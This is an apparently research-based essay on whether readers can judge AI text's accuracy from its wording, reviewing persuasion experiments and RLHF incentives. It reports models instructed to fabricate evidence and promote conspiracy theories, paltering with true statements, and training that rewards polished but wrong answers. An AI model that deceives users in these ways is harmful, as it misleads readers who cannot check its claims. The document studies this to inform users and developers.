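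For example, a garage might know how worn a customer's brakes are, on a scale from 0 to 100 where every value is equally likely. The customer wants to spend in line with the wear, but the garage wants them to spend as if the wear were 10 points higher. The garage therefore can't credibly report an exact figure. If the customer believed it, the garage would add 10, the customer would learn to subtract 10, and the garage would add more.

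The garage can still have reason to be honest if it uses vaguer messages, such as "lightly worn" for wear below 30 and "worn" for wear above 30. A customer who hears "lightly worn" assumes the average for that range, 15, and one who hears "worn" assumes 65. If the wear is exactly 30, the garage wants the customer to act on 40, which is 25 away from either figure, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Below 30 it prefers "lightly worn", and above 30 it prefers "worn". If it wanted to add 25 points or more instead of 10, it would have no reason to be honest even with vague messages.

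When a speaker's and a listener's interests are directly opposed, listeners who understand the situation ignore cheap talk. In *Modeling Strategic Communication*, Crawford (2017) points out that cheap talk can still influence people who think only a step or two ahead about what the speaker wants. Readers who have not adjusted to a new kind of writer may therefore keep believing messages that are no longer informative.

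A chatbot's text could be informative in the way a friend's remark is, even though a false statement would be just as easy to produce. This depends on which answers the model's training rewarded, not on whether the model has interests. Human raters reward true answers to the extent that they can recognise them, and convincing answers where they can't. Sobel and Crawford also assume that the speaker knows the facts. A model guessing a stranger's birthday doesn't know the date, so even a perfect incentive to be truthful would not make its answer informative. A reader can't tell from the text which answers the training rewarded or whether the model is guessing.

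### What a reader can get out of a text

The practical claim is that most readers of an answer won't notice an error in it, even one that any specialist would catch. Goldman's paper is about a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim to be experts. Goldman traces this problem to Plato's question of how to tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. He calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can find out. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and the novice also struggles to judge how well those statements support the conclusion.

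According to Goldman, a novice can sometimes tell which of two experts knows more without following the details of their debate. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who answers none. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. A single chatbot answer offers less evidence than a debate, because no rival expert is there to object.

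1. People often ask chatbots about matters they don't know well, so many statements in the answers are esoteric to them.
2. Working through the reasons for those statements takes time and skill that many readers lack.
3. These readers therefore fall back on how the answer reads, including how clear and polished it is.
4. Clarity and polish are about as common in false AI text as in true AI text.
5. So these readers cannot reliably tell from the text whether it is accurate, even where a specialist with a free afternoon could.

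*Modes of Communication*, by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), uses a new theorem with a thirty-page proof to illustrate how a reader's time and skill matter. Someone who has only a minute, or who knows little mathematics, gets almost nothing from the proof and has to judge the author instead. For a reader with more time and ability, the proof is solid evidence. In the paper's model, the probability that a reader properly takes in a message is the writer's effort multiplied by the reader's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the writer's effort is 0.9 and the reader's is 0.1, the probability is 9%.

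A language model can rewrite a difficult explanation in simple words, which should help readers, but the philosopher Nguyen gives a reason in *The seductions of clarity* why it can also do harm. Nobody can investigate every question fully, so people need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such signal, and that people keep looking while they are confused. This habit is sensible for anyone with limited time, but it can make them stop before they reach a flaw, so a manipulator only needs to make a flawed account feel clear early on. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, whose painted fronts work as long as nobody tries the doors. An honest writer is at a disadvantage, because the truth may include complications that make an account less clear.

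Nguyen's main cases are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that institutions use. Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The idea does not depend on anyone wanting to deceive. In Nguyen's example, an excellent pastry shop is a bad environment for someone on a diet, whatever the baker intends. Developers who train a model towards answers that people find clear could create a similar problem without intending to.

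Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this habit, in which people more readily accept ideas they find easy to process. Nguyen reports a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of processing is a good guide to truth for people who meet more true statements than false ones. Users of a mostly accurate chatbot are in that situation, so the habit will usually serve them well, which gives them little reason to drop it. How soon they discover a mistake depends on the subject, because a bad theory of bridge-building produces bridges that fall down, while a bad moral argument or account of climate science has no such obvious result.

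Goldman lists four sources of evidence that novices can use besides the experts' arguments: whether other experts agree, what credentials and ratings the expert has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. A reader cannot establish any of these by studying the expert's prose. On interests, he cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug-company funding.

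He thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about whom to trust, and they work even for people who know nothing about the subject. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone's predictions keep coming true, even people who could never have made them have reason to trust that person. Users can judge a chatbot the same way on questions whose answers later become clear.

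### Proofs, contradictions and wary readers

Some texts contain all the evidence a reader needs. A mathematical proof sets out the steps from its assumptions to its conclusion, and a competent reader can check them without looking anything up. Proofs are therefore an exception to the logical claim, which has to be limited to statements about things outside the text. A valid proof is also far better evidence than any surface feature. But most readers cannot follow a thirty-page proof, so the practical claim still applies to them.

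Computer code can be only partly checked from its text. A programmer may see from a short function that it sorts a list correctly, but whether it runs on a particular machine also depends on the software installed there. Running the code would show whether it works, but that is a test, which someone judging by the text alone does not have. Much ordinary advice is also only partly checkable. In the boiler estimate, for example, a reader can check the arithmetic but not the gas saving.

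Readers can also find some falsehoods without outside help. If an answer gives the last ferry as 18:40 in one line and 17:55 in another, at least one of those times is wrong. But an answer can be consistent and still be wrong, like the one that gave a dangerous limit of twelve paracetamol tablets.

A more general objection is that people are harder to fool than Plato's crowd. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. In *How Gullible Are We*, Mercier (2017) reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that these mechanisms work well. People check a message against what they already believe, and adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill.

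A pharmacist would certainly question a dose of twelve tablets, and so would many parents. A defender of the practical claim could reply that the pharmacist is comparing the text with what they remember from other sources, so they are not judging from the text alone. That is correct, but every reader remembers something, so the claim would then apply to almost nobody. It is better to accept the objection and limit the claim to statements that readers cannot check against what they already know, which are also the ones they most need to ask about.

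Vigilance about the source may not work as well for AI, since an expert tone is a poor guide to a chatbot's competence. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that conversational AI may bypass human vigilance without inaccuracy or any intention to deceive. This is a hypothesis, but vigilance clearly has limits, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that AI can talk people into false beliefs. Measuring how many errors readers catch requires experiments.

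### When style goes with error

The argument for the informational claim assumes, without support, that if the effort of writing no longer links the features of a text to its truth, nothing else does. But a model may write in more detail about subjects that its training covered well, in which case detail would be a weak sign of truth. The link may also be negative. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), summarising the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

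GPT-4o's claims were 62% accurate when it was instructed to argue from facts and 78% accurate when it was not. In an equal mix of the two, about 70% of the claims would be true. A reader who could recognise the fact-heavy messages should lower their estimate for a claim in one of them from 70% to 62%. The features of the text would be evidence about accuracy, but most readers would probably take them as a sign that the claim is more likely to be true.

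Surface features can carry evidence about whether an AI text is accurate. If true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones, even a text's persuasiveness would be slight evidence for it. But readers can use such evidence only if they know whether a feature goes with accuracy or inaccuracy, and how strongly. Numerous figures are evidence for an experienced engineer's estimate and against a political message from GPT-4o under that instruction. Reading either text more closely would not reveal this difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found the GPT-4o result by checking a large number of claims, and it may not hold for a different model or a new version of the same one.

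Expressions of doubt help a reader judge accuracy only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. A developer could train a model to write "I'm not sure" mainly when it is likely to be wrong, and its confident answers would then deserve more trust. But another model could use the same words at random. A reader can tell the two models apart only if someone has scored many answers from each for accuracy.

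### The version that survives

The argument applies only to statements about the outside world that the reader cannot already assess. The wording of an AI-generated text cannot establish that such a statement is true or that the system had evidence for it. The wording can indicate that the statement is more or less likely to be true, but the reader needs checked examples of similar text from the same system to know by how much. Contradictions in a text can still show that it contains errors, and a text can prove what follows from its premises.

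For the visitor on the island, a neat and confident "18:40" is therefore about as reliable as the chatbot's record on ferry times. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a visitor with a room on the island can reasonably take the risk, but one with a flight to catch that evening should check the timetable.

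## Experiments on whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Aristotle expected true things to be easier to prove and easier to believe. If that holds for AI, a model should move people further when it argues for a true conclusion than when it argues for a false one. The difference is the *truth advantage*:

truth advantage = shift towards true conclusions − shift towards false conclusions

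The larger the gap between how often true and false claims persuade readers, the more a reader can learn from being convinced. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of a chatbot's conclusions are true, and that it convinces 60% of readers when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a reader who feels convinced should raise the probability that the chatbot is right from 80% to about 86%.

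### An early test with invented evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early experiment in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 subjects that few people have settled views about, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a position from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again.

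The models wrote arguments under four instructions. One asked for a compelling case, one for logical reasoning, and one for an expert's mix of logos, ethos and pathos. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Anthropic's researchers suggested that people may not always check what they read.

That may be right, but only the instruction that permitted invention mentioned facts and statistics. The arguments it produced may have done better because they seemed to offer more evidence, whether true or false. The shifts were also small, since most participants kept their original position or moved by one point.

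Participants were hard to persuade when they already knew the answer. In a control condition, Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and participants' average opinion hardly changed.

### More claims, and a smaller share of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in about 91,000 political conversations and checked their accuracy, so they could separate the amount of evidence from its accuracy. The total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participants and represents 42,357 individuals.

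Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, to describe what other people thought, or to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, beating the basic instruction by 2.29 points. The second-best beat it by 1.37 points, and appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

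Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, accounts for much of the pattern. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Across every combination of model, instruction and training in the experiments, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among the models that companies such as OpenAI had trained as assistants, it explained 75%. These percentages describe differences between combinations, not between participants. They are also associations, since an instruction to supply facts can change a reply's tone and length as well as its number of claims.

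Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. The facts instruction had lowered GPT-4o's share of accurate claims, and it also lowered GPT-4.5's, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had changed only the post-training between the two versions.

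A more persuasive conversation can contain more accurate claims even when a smaller share of its claims are accurate. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average and contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in the average conversation.

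### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The fall in accuracy has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, or models may make more mistakes when they produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by fitting an equation of the following form to the average results of each condition:

change in opinion = *a* + *b* × (number of inaccurate claims) + *c* × (number of all claims)

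If the total number of claims stays the same, the coefficient *b* estimates the effect of a model replacing a true claim with a false one. It should be positive if false claims persuade better, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments.

They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary facts instruction, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, though the drop in persuasive effect could be due to chance. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. This may be because a model asked for one fact after another runs out of well-supported ones, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

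The instruction to fabricate was a weak test because it changed the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or a quarter of a claim in a conversation with ten claims. The equation is better evidence, but conditions with many claims also tend to have many false ones, which makes their effects hard to separate. A *b* that is not clearly positive could be zero or negative, and a negative *b* would mean that true claims persuade better than false ones.

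This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an order to fabricate with an instruction that also asked for facts, while Anthropic compared permission to fabricate with instructions that didn't ask for facts. Evidence persuaded people in both experiments, but neither gives good reason to think that it persuaded them more because it was false.

### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

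Many political positions are neither true nor false, so experiments on them can show whether true *claims* persuade better but not whether true *conclusions* do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, revised version) used conspiracy theories to study conclusions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI model to promote or debunk the theory.

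Because everyone started undecided, the two kinds of argument were not tested on different kinds of people, such as committed believers and committed sceptics. An automated fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so debunking a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its normal safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked it. The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a truth advantage of about 1 point to a disadvantage of about 4, so a large truth advantage is unlikely for this model.

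The second experiment gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o. Despite its safeguards, it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, as often as the altered version had. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it promoted a theory and fell by 12.9 points when it debunked one, and the sizes of these changes again did not differ significantly. But 22.8% of its supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 4.5% when it debunked one.

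Participants also liked the promoting AI more than the debunking AI. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they got more new information from it. Their trust in AI also rose more. The researchers suggest that the promoting AI supported participants' own judgement, since they had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

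One passage in the paper reports the opposite, that participants rated the AI higher when it debunked. This is probably a slip, because the abstract, the discussion and the detailed figures from the first two experiments all report higher ratings for the promoting AI. The passage also gives a difference in trust of 0.09 standard deviations, the same as the difference in favour of the promoting AI in both of those experiments.

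Debunking produced more large changes in belief than promotion did, an advantage for the truth that the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Promotion made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up. Part of this gap may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The later experiments also found more large changes from debunking.

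### Truthful instructions and reluctant models

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues kept the ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell to 5.9%. Debunking still lowered belief by 10.98 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.55. The added instruction produced a clear truth advantage of 6.4 points.

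The instruction worked in two ways. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was less effective than without the instruction.

The researchers attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, but their figures suggest a more even split. If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.55, the other conversations must have raised belief by nearly 8 points. By this calculation, slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 points came from weaker arguments. That belief still rose on average also shows that a model can promote a false theory with mostly true statements, a practice called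 paltering.

The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time. They kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. The table combines results for three of them with the earlier ones. The truth advantage is the fall in belief minus the rise, and the false claims are those the model made in support of the theory.

| Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | Truth advantage | False claims when promoting |
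|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 did, and the share of its claims that were false was about half as large as theirs. This fits the finding from the political experiments that false claims in themselves add little to persuasiveness. But the estimated differences between models are imprecise, because each group in the fourth experiment had only about 160 people.

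The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly would not promote the theories. It tried to in 21.4% of conversations, refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose AI was instructed to raise it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims in that group were false.

The truth's advantage with GPT-5.2 came mainly from the model's behaviour, not from participants' ability to spot a bad argument. The other three models, also leading products with normal safeguards, promoted the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations, so a reader cannot assume that a capable model will decline to argue for something false.

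### Corrections and public posts

After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below.

One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour started at 49. It rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

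In the fourth experiment, people who had heard a theory debunked also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking still had an effect afterwards. Correction therefore gave true claims an advantage that they had not had in the first round of persuasion. But these corrections came immediately, from a system with access to the whole conversation, and with a notice that the AI had used false information. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have none of that help unless they sought it out.

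The truth advantage was clearest in what people said they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the proportion who would publish a post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 points with Grok 4, but neither rise was statistically significant. There was no reliable change with Gemini 3 Pro.

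This pattern appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody published anything, so the result depends on how well stated intentions predict real posts.

### Questions with right and wrong answers

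A quiz is a stricter test of truth than a conspiracy theory because researchers can choose questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. During each question, the others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

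Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of true claims, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without help. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, to 82.4%, when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it by 15.1 points, to 55.1%, when it argued for the wrong one.

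By that measure, truth had a small disadvantage. But scores had less room to rise than to fall. When Claude was right, it closed about 41% of the gap between the solo score and a perfect one. When it was wrong, it removed about 22% of the correct answers. By this second measure, truth had a clear advantage. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern: a gain of 8.3 points (34% of the possible gain) and a loss of 17.5 points (23% of the possible loss). The size and direction of any truth advantage in this experiment therefore depend on the measure used.

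Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points), perhaps because almost everyone already accepted the right ones. Its messages were about five times as long as the humans' and used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". A statistical analysis linked those words to part of Claude's success, but the researchers only counted words, so some other feature of its writing that accompanies them may explain the link.

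The share of quiz takers who followed Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its right answers did not fall significantly. People who stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while an AI argued against it followed that AI less afterwards. Liu and colleagues conclude that these people had noticed the AI was unreliable.

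That kind of learning requires some knowledge of the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that most people find hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two answers got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with a model that argued for a preset answer.

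When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a model 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two models as equally persuasive without feedback.

A good record could also make a false answer more convincing. In the first experiment, some participants talked with a model that was right in four conversations in a row. In the fifth, it shifted their confidence towards its answer by 45 points on average, and by 46 points among the 24 people to whom it gave a false answer.

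Jones and colleagues tested directly whether true claims persuade better than false ones, and found little advantage. Right answers persuaded better only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. True claims had no advantage when the AI just named an answer as correct, without a conversation. The quiz takers in the experiment with Claude may have detected its errors because they already knew about 70% of the answers. People whose own answers were no better than guesses learned of the errors only from the feedback.

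### Which models, topics and readers

How persuasive AI is depends heavily on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz experiment with Claude. On average, AI and human persuaders did about equally well, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. But AI was clearly ahead in some studies and humans were ahead in others, and about 76% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce.

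Together, the AI model, the subject, and the format (a conversation or a single message) explained about 82% of the real differences between the studies' results. None of the three had a significant effect by itself. The combined analysis covered only twelve results, so it may have fitted chance patterns in the data.

The meta-analysis compared AI with humans, so it does not estimate how much more persuasive true claims are than false ones. It is still a reason to doubt that a truth advantage found in one experiment will carry over to another setting. Format matters in larger experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by 2.9 points more in conversation.

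The best-supported conclusion is that a model's truth advantage depends on what its developer or user has told or trained it to do. GPT-4o had no truth advantage when it could invent evidence, but it had a clear one when it had to be truthful. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were both advanced models with safeguards, but one promoted conspiracy theories well and the other mostly argued against them. These findings apply to the versions researchers tested, and two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed considerably in accuracy.

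The topic matters because it determines what people can check against their own knowledge. Participants held on to what they knew about the freezing point of water, and they learned to resist some wrong quiz answers, but they had little ability to resist persuasion about conspiracy theories and hard physics questions. The effect also varied between conspiracy theories: the gap in belief between people who heard a theory promoted and people who heard it debunked was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

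It is less clear which readers benefit from a truth advantage. Costello and colleagues found that AI changed people's views more if they trusted it, and less if they used AI frequently or had more education. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference. But these results combine shifts in both directions. Someone who is hard for AI to persuade is protected from its false arguments but also gets less from its true ones. The evidence for a truth advantage among particular readers comes mainly from the quiz experiments, where people with their own knowledge or confidence showed the advantage.

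All these experiments gave the AI a side to argue. In ordinary use, a chatbot's false conclusions are more often mistakes, which may be easier or harder to believe than a deliberate case for a falsehood. If GPT-4o were as likely to promote a false conspiracy theory as to debunk one, then convincing an undecided reader would be almost no evidence that GPT-4o was right. Being convinced by GPT-5.2 would be better evidence, because it seldom argued for the false side.

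## Readers, raters and AI judges who see only the text

Readers might catch a chatbot's ordinary mistakes more easily than a deliberate argument for something false, because the explanation given with a mistake could be vague or muddled. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI answer and little else. The results matter to developers too, because they use people's ratings to train models.

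### How well readers spot mistakes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed each participant 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions came from multiple-choice exams and others were trivia. The researchers asked the people who judged trivia answers not to look anything up.

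To score these estimates, the researchers compared every right answer with every wrong one:

score = share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher estimate

Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The researchers also scored the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display.

| Model | Questions | Readers' score | Score of the model's own probabilities |
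|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities separated the two much better, so the models contained evidence about their errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling which were right. On that measure, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

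Participants trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am sure", but the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's own probabilities, so the phrases carried no information about accuracy. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's probability, readers' scores rose above those for ordinary explanations. However, no participant used a chatbot that matched its phrases to its probabilities.

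The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who were used to more accurate chatbots may therefore have overestimated the models, but that would not explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They probably lacked the knowledge to do so. On the exam questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions.

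Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how much this harms readers' accuracy when the AI is wrong. They asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true. Some participants saw only the claim, some saw it with an explanation by an early version of ChatGPT, and some saw it with ten Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of claims they judged correctly.

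| Help given | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |

The explanations helped on average because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Someone who always copied its verdict would have scored about 78%, slightly more than the people who read and considered its explanations. Readers accepted its verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was convinced should have raised their estimate that ChatGPT was right only from 78% to about 83%.

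Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. People who saw only the Wikipedia passages were misled less often, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who saw only the explanation. A third group saw ChatGPT argue both sides, and a fourth saw its explanation together with the passages. Both relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate overall than the group with passages alone. Each group had only 16 people, so the figures for claims that ChatGPT got wrong are rough.

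Results were more encouraging for medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice about symptoms, participants often recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers varied, and a confident or tentative tone made little difference. A possible reason is that many people know something about common symptoms and can check the advice against that knowledge. Trust was slightly higher among people who rated their own health knowledge as low, which fits that explanation.

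Readers who cannot make such a comparison have to go by other features. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and said that checking overwhelmed them. Readers also may not be able to tell from their own confidence that an argument is flawed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments with fallacies as less logical, but they were about as confident in those judgements as in their judgements of comments without fallacies.

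### What an explanation adds to a verdict

A chatbot can change people's beliefs just by calling a statement true or false. To find out how much the explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the verdict.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. The researchers used GPT-3 to complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each statement, which gave them an honest and a deceptive explanation.

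A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the combined effect came from the verdict.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not have used those features to tell them apart. But the result doesn't establish that falsehoods are easier to argue for. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't doubt it much more after an honest explanation, but could come to believe it after a deceptive one. Costello and colleagues reduced this problem in their conspiracy experiments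 by recruiting undecided people.

Readers resisted some bad logic. According to one false headline, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood was planning an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. GPT-3's deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that the headline was true, and a reader can notice this without looking anything up. Deceptive explanations with this kind of gap raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those without it. The gap made no significant difference for true headlines. Careful reading doesn't help in this way when a false conclusion follows logically from a false premise.

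Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but they did not measure what these participants actually knew.

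GPT-3 is an old model, and the researchers selected its better explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment with GPT-4o, which they did not instruct to deceive (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). They gave 320 people a table of facts about a person and asked them to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group got no explanation, and the others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

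The four groups were about equally accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but this did not make them more accurate, because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30% of people in the prediction-only and neutral groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

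The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. Marusich and colleagues warn that it is hard to write texts that differ only in persuasiveness. In their own experiment, the instruction to be extremely persuasive also produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Making the boiler estimate more persuasive would raise the same problem. A model might add figures, praise the customer or leave out a caveat, and any of these changes could explain a difference in the customer's response.

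### How training on ratings can reward error

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they adjust the chatbot so that a reward model predicts higher human ratings for its answers. This process involves three quantities that can differ for the same answer:

- *True correctness* is whether the answer is right, as experts with plenty of time might establish.
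- The *human rating* is the verdict of a person with limited time and knowledge.
- The *reward model's estimate* is a prediction of that verdict.

RLHF directly increases only the reward model's estimate. Suppose raters approve answers at these invented rates, and the reward model predicts them perfectly:

| Style | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% |
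| Polished | 85% | 75% |

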